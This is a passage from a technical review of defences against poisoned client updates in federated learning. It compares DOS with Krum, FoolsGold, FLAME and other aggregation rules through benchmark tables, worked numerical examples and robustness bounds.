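- **IPM** (inner product manipulation) sends the reverse of the average honest update.
- **Fang**, named after the lead author of the paper that proposed it, pushes parameters against the direction in which honest training would move them.
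- **Mimic** copies an honest client, so that this client counts for more than it should.
- **Scaling** sends the average honest update multiplied by ten.
- **Min-Max** adjusts the strength of a harmful update to do as much damage as possible to the defence in use.

The next table gives F1 scores averaged over the last five rounds. With ten equally common classes, a model that puts every image in the same class has an average F1 of about 0.02, so scores near that level mean training has failed completely.

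| Attack | CIFAR-10, DOS | CIFAR-10, FedAvg | EuroSAT, DOS | EuroSAT, FedAvg | FedISIC, DOS | FedISIC, FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIE | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| IPM | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Fang | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Label flipping | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Mimic | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
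| Scaling | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Min-Max | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| No attack | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Mean | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

DOS did well against ALIE on CIFAR-10, which is unexpected because ALIE was designed to evade defences that look for outliers. DOS scored 0.82, the second-highest of all the defences and above FedSECA's 0.72. The two attackers sent almost the same update, close to the honest average. DOS also penalises clients for being unusually close to others, which may have helped it here.

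Min-Max defeated DOS on all three datasets. This kind of test was missing in 2022, and the result suggests that an attacker who knows the defence can get around it.

DOS did much worse than FedAvg against the IPM attack on EuroSAT, scoring 0.22 to FedAvg's 0.90. FedAvg takes a plain average, so the five honest clients outweigh the two attackers, who send the honest average multiplied by about -1.3. The model still moves in the right direction, at about a third of the normal speed. It would move backwards only if the attackers had more than 43% of the weight. DOS probably gave them more than the 29% they have under FedAvg.

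Geometry may explain this result. Suppose the five honest changes have length 1 and are at right angles. Their average has length 0.45, so the attackers' vector has length 0.58. That vector is 1.36 from each honest change, and the honest changes are 1.41 from each other, so the attackers look normal by Euclidean distance. Their direction is suspicious, but DOS computes cosine distances between full parameters, which makes a reversed change hard to see.

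### The cost when nobody attacks

Without an attack, DOS was almost as good as FedAvg on CIFAR-10 and scored 0.05 lower on EuroSAT. On FedISIC it scored 0.49, against FedAvg's 0.77. Hospitals with data like these would lose a lot of performance by using DOS and gain little protection. Under five of the seven attacks DOS did no better than FedAvg, and under scaling both failed. DOS had a useful advantage only under the Fang attack.

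The concentration of weight on a few clients may be a cause, but this is a guess because Benjamin and colleagues did not report the weights that DOS assigned. Other methods have had the same problem. FedSECA scored only 0.51 on FedISIC without an attack, which its designers attribute to the loss of fine details in the gradients. Li and colleagues compared eight aggregation rules in 2023 and found that some failed on heterogeneous data even when every client was honest.

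### DOS beside other defences

The next table compares DOS with several other methods. Benjamin and colleagues treat a score below 0.2 as a collapse, and the last column shows the number of collapses across all 21 combinations of attack and dataset. The means include the runs without an attack.

| Method | CIFAR-10 mean | EuroSAT mean | FedISIC mean | Collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedSECA | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0 |
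| FLDetector | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 2 |
| Huber loss | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 3 |
| DOS | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 7 |
| Krum | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 7 |
| Centred clipping | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 8 |
| Geometric median | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 9 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 11 |
| FedAvg | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 11 |

FLDetector looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent with their earlier updates. The Huber-loss method is a compromise between the mean and the geometric median. Centred clipping shortens updates that lie far from the previous round's result.

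DOS ranked in the middle of this group on CIFAR-10, did fairly well on EuroSAT and ranked near the bottom on FedISIC. It collapsed less often than the geometric median, which is consistent with the 2022 results. But apart from FedSECA, the method that collapsed least often does not rely on comparing clients within a single round.

Some of the baselines were at a disadvantage. The trimmed mean dropped 20% of the values at each end, which is only one client out of five, so if both attackers push a parameter the same way, one attacker's value remains in the average. The comparison also gives a single figure for each combination, with no measure of variation between runs. That matters little for a fall from 0.87 to 0.02, but it makes close rankings unreliable.

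### Why the results differ

The two studies agree where their conditions are most alike. Label flipping did little damage to DOS on the X-rays, CIFAR-10 or EuroSAT, but it did more on FedISIC. Most attackers in the 2022 study sent noise or their full parameters multiplied by a large factor, without using the honest updates. In the FedSECA study, the two attackers built most of their updates from the honest ones and sent nearly the same update as each other.

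DOS withstood scaling in 2022 but later failed against it on two datasets out of three. The share of malicious clients may help explain the difference. The table below gives a rough calculation from the published COPOD formula. It assumes that the two attackers send identical distant updates, that the honest clients score at the lower bound for their average, and that both distance matrices give the same scores. The "step" is how far the global model moves in a round, as a multiple of the average honest update, when the attackers send ten times that average.

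| Dataset | Clients | Attackers' weight under DOS | Step, DOS | Step, FedAvg | F1, DOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 19% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 0.02 |
| FedISIC | 6 | 7% | 1.6 | 4.0 | 0.10 |
| EuroSAT | 7 | 2% | 1.2 | 3.6 | 0.92 |

One or two more honest clients make a large difference to the attackers' weight, and the estimates follow the same order as the F1 scores. The Fang results also follow this order, at 0.04, 0.51 and 0.93. DOS reduces the attackers' weight but never to zero, and with five clients the remaining weight may be enough to destabilise training. The share of malicious clients cannot fully explain the results, because the datasets and models also differ. The CIFAR-10 model started from random parameters, and Benjamin and colleagues note that a pretrained model is harder to disrupt because it needs only small updates.

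The two papers also measure success differently. The 2022 table averages AUC over all rounds, so a late decline would only partly show in the average, while the FedSECA table uses the last five rounds, when any damage has had time to build up. A drop of 0.03 in AUC is also not directly comparable to a drop of 0.03 in F1.

A related defence, *ASMR* (Konstantin, Fuchs and Mukhopadhyay, 2025), gives some support to the idea that distances between clients work best against attackers who act independently. It computes the cosine distance between every pair of clients' full parameters and excludes the clients farthest from the rest. The experiments used ten clients and images of colorectal tissue. Three of the clients sent noise, reversed their updates or trained on images with simulated flaws such as grease spots.

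ASMR detected noise better than two of the three rival defences, even though one of those two was given the number of clients to exclude. When the three kinds of fault occurred together, Multi-Krum, which keeps several updates instead of one and was also given the number, was 2.8% more accurate than ASMR. But only ASMR remained robust when the number of faulty clients changed from round to round. Konstantin and colleagues did not compare ASMR with DOS, and they assumed that malicious clients do not cooperate. Their clients also had homogeneous data, so the experiment did not test ASMR on hospitals as different as those in FedISIC.

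## Other ways to score clients from their distances

DOS lowers a client's weight when its distances have extreme ranks. Other defences use the same pairwise distances but look for different patterns, such as a client that is far from its nearest neighbours, outside the main group, or too similar to another client. These rules can make opposite decisions. With the five clients from the worked example, A = (10, 0), B = (9, 2), C = (12, 3), D = (10, −2) and the malicious M = (40, 4), one rule below discards only the honest client D, and another keeps only D.

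### Krum and Multi-Krum

Blanchard and colleagues designed Krum, which scores client i by its squared Euclidean distances to its nearest neighbours:

s(i) = Σ |Vᵢ − Vⱼ|², summed over the n − f − 2 clients j closest to i

Here f is the number of malicious clients that the server assumes. The server keeps the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. With five clients and f = 1, each score covers two neighbours:

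| Client | Two smallest squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5 | 9 |
| B | 5, 10 | 15 |
| C | 10, 13 | 23 |
| D | 4, 17 | 21 |
| M | 785, 916 | 1,701 |

Krum selects A, so the new global model is (10, 0). This is 0.79 from the honest average of (10.25, 0.75), while the model produced by DOS was 0.88 away.

The score leaves out the farthest clients because two attackers could otherwise exploit those distances. If a sixth client sends (16.2, 1.4), the average of the other five, its squared distances to all the others add up to 736. The lowest total for an honest client is C's 857, so a rule that counted every distance would select the attacker. Krum with f = 2 again counts only the two nearest neighbours, which gives the sixth client a score of 61, worse than A's 9.

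The server has to choose f, and setting it too high or too low can do harm. Suppose the sixth client instead sends an exact copy of M. If the server sets f = 3, each score covers one neighbour, both copies score zero, and Krum selects one of them. Blanchard and colleagues rule this out by requiring 2f + 2 < n, which ensures that at least two of the neighbours in a malicious client's score are honest. With ten clients, f can be at most 3. Most of the DOS experiments tested Krum with four attackers among ten clients, a case its original proof does not cover.

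Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates, often n − f of them, so it discards fewer honest updates than Krum. With f = 1 it averages A, B, C and D, which gives exactly the honest average. But if there are two copies of M and the server still assumes f = 1, Multi-Krum averages five of the six updates, including one copy of M. The server can therefore make Krum fail by setting f too high, or Multi-Krum by setting it too low.

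Yang and Imam (2025), in *Secure and Private Federated Learning*, estimate f from the distances. For each client, the server sorts the squared distances and splits them into two groups with the least variation within the groups. Client A's row is 0, 4, 5, 13 and 916, which splits before 916, so the estimate is one malicious client. A very distant vector can move the split outwards, which leaves a nearer attacker grouped with the honest clients, so the server first drops extreme distances. Yang and Imam tested the method with 48 malicious clients out of 100, the most that Krum's condition allows. In most cases, its accuracy was comparable to that of Krum and Multi-Krum, which both require f in advance.

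### What Krum guarantees and DOS does not

The 2017 proof for Krum assumes that clients have homogeneous data and that their gradients have fairly little noise. With ten clients, up to three of them malicious (f = 3), the noise in an honest gradient must be less than about a ninth of the true gradient's length. This condition is hard to meet late in training, when gradients shrink.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a criterion that also covers heterogeneous data. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and every group S of n − f of them,

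|F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S|² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σ |xᵢ − x̄_S|², summed over i in S

Here x̄_S is the average of the group. The server can't identify the honest group, so the inequality has to hold for every group. It limits the squared error to κ times the variance of the honest updates. In the example that variance is 4.875 and Krum's squared error is 0.625, a ratio of 0.13, but κ has to be large enough for the worst case.

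No rule can achieve a κ below f/(n − 2f). For example, suppose that one of five clients is malicious, and that four clients send 0 and the fifth sends 1. If the fifth client is malicious, the honest clients all agree, so the rule must return 0. But if one of the others is malicious instead, the honest average is 1/4 and the variance is 3/16. The squared error is then 1/16, which is 1/3 of the variance, so κ must be at least 1/3.

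Allouah and colleagues proved that Krum is (f, κ)-robust with κ = 6(n − f)/(n − 2f). Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, then defined an optimal coefficient, κ*, as the smallest κ that works for a given rule. They lowered Krum's constant from 6 to (√2 + 1)², or about 5.83, and gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. Blanchard and colleagues had only sketched a proof for a slower version that reruns Krum after each selection. When Multi-Krum averages n − f updates, the new bound is

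κ* ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f) · [ √((n − 2f)/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f) ]²

For ten clients, the formulas give these values:

| Malicious clients | Krum, 2023 bound | Krum, 2026 bound | Multi-Krum, 2026 bound | Limit for any rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 2.6 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 18.0 | 17.5 | 17.3 | 2.0 |

Multi-Krum's upper bound on κ* is much lower than Krum's with one attacker, but only slightly lower with four. These upper bounds do not prove that Multi-Krum's worst case is better than Krum's, because the possible ranges overlap. With one attacker, Bareilles and colleagues can only place Krum's κ* between 0.8 and 6.6, and Multi-Krum's between 0.5 and 2.6.

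A smaller coefficient κ gives a stronger guarantee for training. Allouah and colleagues showed that after many rounds of gradient descent, the squared length of the honest clients' average gradient is at most about 4κG², where G² limits how much their individual gradients differ from that average. If all honest clients have the same data, G is zero and the attackers can't stop the model from reaching a flat point of the loss.

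They also proposed nearest neighbour mixing, a step that improves weaker rules. Before applying the rule, the server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. In the example, A, B, C and D all become (10.25, 0.75) and M becomes (18, 1.25) when f = 1. Krum then returns the honest average exactly.

DOS's formula rules out a comparable guarantee. A single attacker can move the result arbitrarily far without affecting the variance of the honest updates, so no finite κ can satisfy the inequality, even for f = 1. Shortening long updates to the median length would limit how far the attacker could move the result, but it would not make the guarantee possible. If the honest updates were nearly identical, their variance would approach zero, and the attacker's remaining weight would still pull the result away from them.

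However, a guarantee does not ensure good accuracy. In the tests by Benjamin and colleagues, Krum had lower average scores than DOS on all three datasets. In a 2023 study of eight aggregation rules, Li and colleagues gave 20 clients very different mixtures of CIFAR-10 classes. Under FedAvg with no attackers, averaging reached 63% accuracy and Krum reached 27%. Krum uses a single client's update, which was a poor substitute for the average when many clients had no examples of some classes.

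### Density and connectivity

Krum compares every client on the same scale. The local outlier factor (LOF), one of the detectors that Alkhunaizi and colleagues passed over for DOS, judges each client against its own neighbours, so a client in a loose group isn't suspicious merely because another group is tighter. With k neighbours, it takes three steps:

1. The reachability distance from p to a neighbour o is the larger of two numbers, the distance between p and o, and the distance from o to its own k-th neighbour. This stops very small distances from dominating.
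2. The local density of p is one divided by its average reachability distance to its k neighbours.
3. The score is the average density of p's neighbours divided by the density of p.

A LOF score near 1 is normal. With k = 2 and Euclidean distances, A, B, C, D and M score 1.20, 0.83, 1.04, 0.98 and 8.3. If M sends (400, 40) instead, its LOF score rises to 111, but its COPOD score would not change. Using LOF scores in the softmax from DOS would therefore give a lone attacker less weight the farther its update was from the others. Colluding attackers could still defeat LOF by sending identical updates.

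The connectivity-based outlier factor (COF) uses the length of a chain instead of density. It links a client to its neighbours one after another and compares the average link length with the neighbours' own averages. Clients spread along a line lie in a sparse region, but the links between them are short, so COF gives them normal scores.

Ding, Yang and Huang, in *FedDLAD*, presented at the IJCAI conference in 2025, applied COF to cosine distances between clients' full parameters. Their defence against backdoors has four steps:

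1. COF scores divide the clients into a trusted and an untrusted group.
2. For each parameter, the server finds the interquartile range of the clients' changes, which spans the middle half of the values. It reverses the sign of any value too far outside that range.
3. The server averages the trusted clients' changes. It then "pardons" a limited number of untrusted clients, choosing those whose changes point most nearly the same way as this average.
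4. It combines the trusted average with the pardoned changes, giving each part a weight based on its number of clients.

The second step checks the parameters, and the experiments show that the defence depends on this check. Ding and colleagues used 50 clients, 20% of them malicious, and sampled half the clients in each round. Attack success is the backdoor accuracy on images that contain the trigger.

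| Steps in use, heterogeneous data | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COF only | 96.3% | 85.6% | 50.0% |
| COF and sign reversal | 1.8% | 1.8% | 8.2% |
| All steps | 3.5% | 0.5% | 4.7% |

With homogeneous data, COF alone kept attack success at or below 0.5% on all three datasets. With heterogeneous data, attack success averaged 77.3%, and COF did little better than FedAvg on the first two datasets. The pardon step raised ordinary accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on average, so the server had been excluding useful clients without it.

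In the experiments, reversing the sign of a suspicious value worked better than replacing the value with zero or the median, both of which left attack success on CIFAR-10 above 40%. Reversal is a strange remedy, because it turns 1,000 into −1,000, which harms an average just as much. None of the attacks tested was designed to exploit it.

### Clustering by direction

Clustering groups clients instead of scoring each one. Agglomerative clustering starts with every client in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. Li and colleagues tested a version that defines the distance between two groups as the average cosine distance between their members. Merging stops when two groups remain, and the server averages the larger one.

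On the five example clients, the server first merges B with C, then A with M, and then joins these two pairs. It keeps A, B, C and M and discards D, whose direction differs most from the others. The result is (17.75, 2.25), which is farther from the honest average than FedAvg's (16.2, 1.4). The method fails badly here because M is unusual only in its length, and cosine distance does not depend on length.

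Li and colleagues proposed ClippedClustering to fix this. Before clustering, the server shortens every change longer than the median length of the changes received so far. If we take the median from this round alone, the example gives (9.76, 1.37). The server still discards D, but M can no longer do much damage.

Their experiments with 20 clients, five of them malicious, show how much clipping matters. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10 under FedAvg:

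| Attack | Clustering, homogeneous | Clipped, homogeneous | Clustering, heterogeneous | Clipped, heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2% | 79.7% | 61.5% | 62.5% |
| Noise | 10.0% | 78.8% | 10.0% | 48.6% |
| Honest average times −100 | 10.0% | 78.4% | 10.0% | 31.2% |

An accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing. The last attack reverses the update's direction as well as changing its length, so cosine distance should often reveal it. But training lasted 600 rounds, and missing a single malicious update may be enough to ruin the model when that update is 100 times too long.

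Clipping sometimes made clustering worse. In a variant where clients sent a single gradient per round, the ALIE attack reduced ClippedClustering to 10% on homogeneous data, while clustering without clipping kept 77.5%. Li and colleagues also designed an attack on their own method. The attacker works out how similar a vector must be to the larger honest group to join it, then turns the vector as far from the honest average as that limit allows.

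*FLAME* does not fix the number of groups. Splitting clients into two groups always excludes at least one client, even if all of them are honest, and an attacker can exploit a fixed number of groups by sending several kinds of malicious update. In one of the paper's examples, some attackers planted a backdoor while others sent random models, and K-means with two clusters put all the backdoored models in the same group as the honest ones.

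FLAME's server instead runs HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups and labels everything else as outliers. Each group must contain at least n/2 + 1 clients, so there can be only one group, and an honest majority should make up most of it. The server then shortens any accepted change longer than the median to the median length. It computes the median over all clients, including rejected ones, which keeps the limit within the range of honest lengths even if the filter has rejected honest clients by mistake.

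### Unusually similar clients

Krum and clustering favour clients that resemble each other. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) proposed the opposite approach, FoolsGold, to defend against sybils, which are multiple accounts controlled by one attacker. An attacker who can create accounts freely can outnumber the honest clients, so FoolsGold does not assume an honest majority. It relies on sybils sharing a goal, which should make their updates more alike than those of clients with different data.

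The server calculates the weights as follows:

1. It adds up each client's changes over all rounds and computes the cosine similarity (one minus the cosine distance) between every pair of totals. Let vᵢ be client i's highest similarity to anyone.
2. If vⱼ is greater than vᵢ, it multiplies the similarity in client i's row by vᵢ/vⱼ. This protects an honest client that happens to resemble a sybil.
3. It sets αᵢ to one minus the highest similarity left in the row, then divides every α by the largest.
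4. The weight is ln(α/(1 − α)) + 0.5, cut off at 0 and 1. An optional factor can make this step steeper.

Suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.98, an honest client has a similarity of 0.5 to one of them, and the largest α is 0.9. The second step lowers the honest client's similarity from 0.5 to 0.26, which raises its final weight from 0.72 to 1. The sybils get a weight of 0. FoolsGold's weights can take any value from 0 to 1, but most clients get 0 or 1, because any α below 0.38 becomes 0 and any α above 0.62 becomes 1.

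Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on handwritten digits, with ten honest clients that each held a single digit. Under plain averaging, two sybils were enough to make the model classify 96.2% of ones as sevens. FoolsGold prevented the attack even with 990 sybils. It did worst against a single attacker, because no other attacker sends similar updates, so Fung and colleagues recommend combining it with a defence such as Multi-Krum.

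Sybils can also disguise their similarity. If two Sybils both want to send (1, 0), one can send (1, 3) and the other (1, −3). The sum is unchanged, but their cosine similarity falls from 1 to −0.8. The server can make this harder by comparing only the parameters that matter most to the model's output, so that Sybils can't hide their similarity by adding differences in the others.

*STAR-FL* (Tabassum and Wu, 2026), a more recent defence against backdoors, also treats similarity as a warning sign. The server compresses each client's change to the model's last layer into two numbers and groups the results into two clusters. It flags the cluster with the higher average cosine similarity, whatever its size. A second test compares each client's change with its own past changes, since the attackers poison their data only in some rounds. Finally, the server reverses the update for every parameter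 on which the remaining clients do not clearly agree about the sign.

The paper describes two ways to combine the tests. In the overview, the server removes clients that both tests flag, but in the algorithm it keeps only clients that both tests clear, which is much stricter.

In experiments with 20 clients, 30% of them malicious, STAR-FL reduced attack success much further than FoolsGold, at some cost in accuracy:

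| Defence | FashionMNIST, attack success | FashionMNIST, accuracy | CIFAR-10, attack success | CIFAR-10, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 100% | 92.3% | 77.5% | 78.1% |
| Sign reversal (RLR) | 48.6% | 91.0% | 43.6% | 74.7% |
| FoolsGold | 39.5% | 91.9% | 71.3% | 75.0% |
| STAR-FL | 3.6% | 90.0% | 4.1% | 72.6% |

RLR, an earlier defence, uses the same kind of sign vote as STAR-FL's last step, so the gap between their results suggests that filtering helps. But when Tabassum and Wu tested STAR-FL's parts separately, the sign vote alone kept attack success to 1.3% on FashionMNIST and 4.7% on CIFAR-10, about as good as the whole system. Only two of the 20 clients in those tests were malicious, and the server sampled ten clients per round. Both attackers were therefore present in only about 24% of rounds, and the other rounds had no pair of similar attackers to find.

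### When the two readings conflict

Krum and FoolsGold give opposite results when malicious clients resemble each other more than honest clients do. For example, suppose seven honest clients send updates of length 1, all at right angles to each other, and three malicious clients send identical updates, also of length 1 and at right angles to the honest ones. The squared distance between any two different updates is 2. With f = 3, Krum scores each client by adding its five smallest squared distances to other clients. An honest client scores 10, while an attacker scores 6 because its distance to each of the other two attackers is zero. Krum therefore selects an attacker, while FoolsGold gives all three attackers zero weight.

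This example satisfies Krum's condition and is consistent with its guarantee. The attacker's vector has a squared error of 1.33 times the honest variance, far below the bound of 10.2. The figure for an honest client's vector would be 1, so the attacker is only slightly worse by this measure. However, the attackers can keep pushing in the same direction over many rounds.

Fung and colleagues saw the same problem in practice. When honest clients' data differed greatly, Multi-Krum removed honest clients and kept sybils, even though the server knew the exact number of sybils.

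The opposite failure occurs when honest clients are very similar. If the five example vectors are taken as changes from a single round, FoolsGold gives D a weight of 1 and every other client a weight of 0. Each of A, B and C points in nearly the same direction as another of them or as M, while D differs just enough to avoid the penalty. The example is a hard one for FoolsGold, because honest changes to a large model often lie almost at right angles to each other. But the method can tell agreement among honest clients from collusion only by how strong the similarity is.

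An attacker who evades one test may become easier to detect with the other. The padded vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3) no longer point in similar directions, but they are about three times as long as the original and lie 6 apart, so a Euclidean outlier score could expose them.

Ding and colleagues tested both kinds of defence on CIFAR-10. Their parameter α, which is unrelated to FoolsGold's α, controls how evenly the classes are spread across clients. A lower α makes the data more heterogeneous.

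| Defence | Attack success, homogeneous | Attack success, α = 1 | Attack success, α = 0.5 | Accuracy, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 86.6% | 84.6% | 85.4% | 77.8% |
| Krum | 1.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 45.6% |
| FLAME | 0.9% | 16.0% | 78.3% | 72.8% |
| FoolsGold | 85.2% | 82.2% | 83.6% | 78.1% |
| FedDLAD | 3.3% | 3.8% | 2.5% | 74.6% |

FLAME's protection fell from almost perfect to almost none as the data became more heterogeneous. Krum blocked the backdoor but reduced accuracy by 32 points. FoolsGold's failure on homogeneous data conflicts with the results of Fung and colleagues, who reported attack success below 1% for every mixture of shared and separate data they tried. Ding and colleagues used a different attack and model, and they were testing a rival method. They attribute the failure to malicious updates not always being very similar.

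### Excluding clients or reducing their weight

Krum, FLAME and clustering give a rejected client zero weight, so the length of its vector cannot affect the result. DOS always gives every client some weight, so its length can. The next table shows the result for the five example clients, first with M at (40, 4) and then with M ten times as long. The average of the honest clients is (10.25, 0.75).

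| Rule | M = (40, 4) | M = (400, 40) |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | (16.2, 1.4) | (88.2, 8.6) |
| Krum, f = 1 | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Multi-Krum, average of four | (10.25, 0.75) | (10.25, 0.75) |
| Cosine clustering | (17.75, 2.25) | (107.75, 11.25) |
| Cosine clustering with clipping | (9.76, 1.37) | (9.76, 1.37) |
| FoolsGold | (10, −2) | (10, −2) |
| DOS | (10.99, 1.23) | (21.4, 2.3) |
| LOF scores in the DOS softmax | (10.19, 0.80) | (10.18, 0.80) |

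The last row is a calculation for this example, not a published defence. It shows that soft weights can withstand a long vector if the score keeps rising with distance. The problem in DOS comes from combining soft weights with a rank-based score.

Excluding clients can remove honest ones in any round. With ten clients and f = 3, Multi-Krum drops three even if all ten are honest, and Krum drops nine. FLAME can keep everyone, but it can also reject almost half. FedDLAD's pardon step readmits some wrongly rejected clients, but only if their changes point roughly the same way as the trusted average, so the most unusual hospitals may stay excluded.

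The methods also differ in what someone has to decide beforehand:

| Method | Choices before training |
|---|---|
| Krum | f |
| Multi-Krum | f and the number of updates to average |
| LOF | number of neighbours |
| FedDLAD | neighbours for COF, width of the normal range, number of pardons |
| FLAME | noise level; the group size follows from the honest majority |
| FoolsGold | steepness of the weights |
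| STAR-FL | memory of past changes, threshold for the sign vote |
| DOS | none in the published description, but the softmax temperature is fixed at −1 |

An administrator can judge a value of f, the assumed maximum number of dishonest clients, by asking whether, for example, three dishonest hospitals out of ten is a plausible limit. The temperature in DOS is harder to judge, because nothing about the hospitals indicates what it should be. ClippedClustering avoids a manual clipping threshold by using the median length of past updates, which attackers cannot move outside the honest range while they are a minority.

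## Detection in parameter space compared with detection in distance space

Alkhunaizi and colleagues say that DOS looks for outliers among the distances between clients, whereas Krum, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan look for them directly among the model parameters. This is accurate for the median and the trimmed mean, which never compute a distance, but wrong for Krum, which scores each client by its squared distances to its nearest neighbours. The DOS paper describes Krum as measuring each client's distance from the average update, which may explain the mistake. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) and *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (2022) both list Krum among the distance-based defences.

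DOS and Krum therefore both start from a matrix of pairwise distances but use it differently. The distinction between parameter space and distance space does apply to other methods, but it depends on what information a distance matrix keeps and loses.

### One parameter at a time

The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately. For the five example clients, A = (10, 0), B = (9, 2), C = (12, 3), D = (10, −2) and the malicious M = (40, 4), the sorted values are 9, 10, 10, 12, 40 for the first parameter and −2, 0, 2, 3, 4 for the second. The median is (10, 2). A trimmed mean that drops one value from each end gives (10.67, 1.67). The median is 1.27 away from the honest average of (10.25, 0.75) and the trimmed mean is 1.01 away, both slightly worse than the 0.88 for DOS.

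If M sends (400, 40), neither result changes, but the DOS result moves to (21.4, 2.3). When most clients are honest, the median of each parameter always lies between the lowest and highest honest values. The same is true of the trimmed mean if the server drops at least as many values from each end as there are malicious clients.

Even without an attack, the coordinate-wise median can lose what honest clients learned. If three honest clients send the changes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), their average is (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), but their median is (0, 0, 0), so the server leaves the model unchanged.

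Checking each parameter separately also misses attacks spread thinly across many parameters. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *SpectralKrum*, point out that a vector can be small in every parameter yet large overall. For example, a shift of 0.01 in each of a million parameters has length 10. If honest values also vary by about 0.01, none of the shifted values looks unusual.

The opposite attack puts the whole shift into one parameter. Suppose each honest client's noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of the million parameters, so that honest clients are about 14.1 apart. A malicious client sends the common part of the honest updates, without noise, and adds 10 to a single parameter. That value is 1,000 standard deviations from the honest ones, so it barely affects the median. But the client is also about 14.1 from every honest client, so its Euclidean distances look normal.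 Shejwalkar and Houmansadr explain in *Manipulating the Byzantine* that Bulyan's designers were responding to this weakness. Bulyan selects several updates, much as Multi-Krum does, and then takes their trimmed mean. It requires at least 4f + 3 clients to tolerate f attackers, so a federation of ten can tolerate only one.

A shift spread thinly over many parameters and a shift concentrated in a few produce nearly the same distances to the honest clients when the two shifts have the same length. A distance matrix therefore does not show how a difference is spread over the parameters.

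### What a Euclidean distance matrix keeps

A matrix of Euclidean distances does preserve the whole arrangement of the clients relative to each other. Let D² be the matrix of squared distances between n clients, and let J = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of n ones. Then

B = −½ J D² J

has the entries

Bᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x̄) · (xⱼ − x̄)

where xᵢ is client i's update and x̄ is the average update. Multiplying by J on both sides subtracts each row's mean and each column's mean and adds back the overall mean, which is why the operation is called double centring. It works because

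|xᵢ − xⱼ|² = |xᵢ|² + |xⱼ|² − 2xᵢ · xⱼ

The term |xᵢ|² is constant along a row and |xⱼ|² is constant down a column, so centring removes both. Only the inner products remain, now measured from the average.

Suppose three clients send P = (1, 1), Q = (7, 1) and R = (4, 4). Their squared distances are

| D² | P | Q | R | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 36 | 18 | 18 |
| Q | 36 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
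| R | 18 | 18 | 0 | 12 |

The overall mean is 16, so the entry for P and Q is −½ (36 − 18 − 18 + 16) = −8. The full result is

| B | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | −8 | −2 |
| Q | −8 | 10 | −2 |
| R | −2 | −2 | 4 |

We can confirm this from the parameters. The average update is (4, 2), so the centred updates are (−3, −1), (3, −1) and (0, 2), and the inner product of the first two is −9 + 1 = −8.

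B also gives the results of principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the updates vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. A client's score on a component is its position along that direction. Each component with non-zero variation corresponds to an eigenvalue λ of B with a unit eigenvector u, and the clients' scores on it are √λ · u. In this example, the non-zero eigenvalues are 18 and 6, and the scores are (−3, 3, 0) and (−1, −1, 2). These match the centred coordinates because the components in this example lie along the parameter axes. The sign of each set of scores is arbitrary.

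The distances do not show which parameters differ. If Q sends (1, 7) instead of (7, 1), all three distances and B stay the same, but P and Q now differ only in the second parameter rather than only in the first. If the two parameters belonged to different layers, the server could not tell from the distances which layer was affected. The gap of 6 between P and Q could also come from a difference of 0.006 in each of a million parameters.

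The 45 Euclidean distances between ten clients' updates determine how the updates are arranged, up to translation, rotation and reflection, however large the model is. Ten centred updates span at most nine dimensions, so nine coordinates per client fully describe the arrangement. Cosine distances also determine the arrangement of updates rescaled to length 1, because the squared Euclidean distance between two unit vectors is twice their cosine distance.

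DOS uses only part of the information in the pairwise distances. COPOD replaces the distances in each column with ranks, so the scores barely depend on the magnitudes of the distances, which double centring requires.

### Spectral filtering

Many defences apply PCA to the updates and then work only with the clients' PCA scores. If the server runs PCA on the full updates from the current round, it could get the same scores from the distance matrix. In that case, the defence does its calculation in parameter space but uses only information that the pairwise distances already contain.

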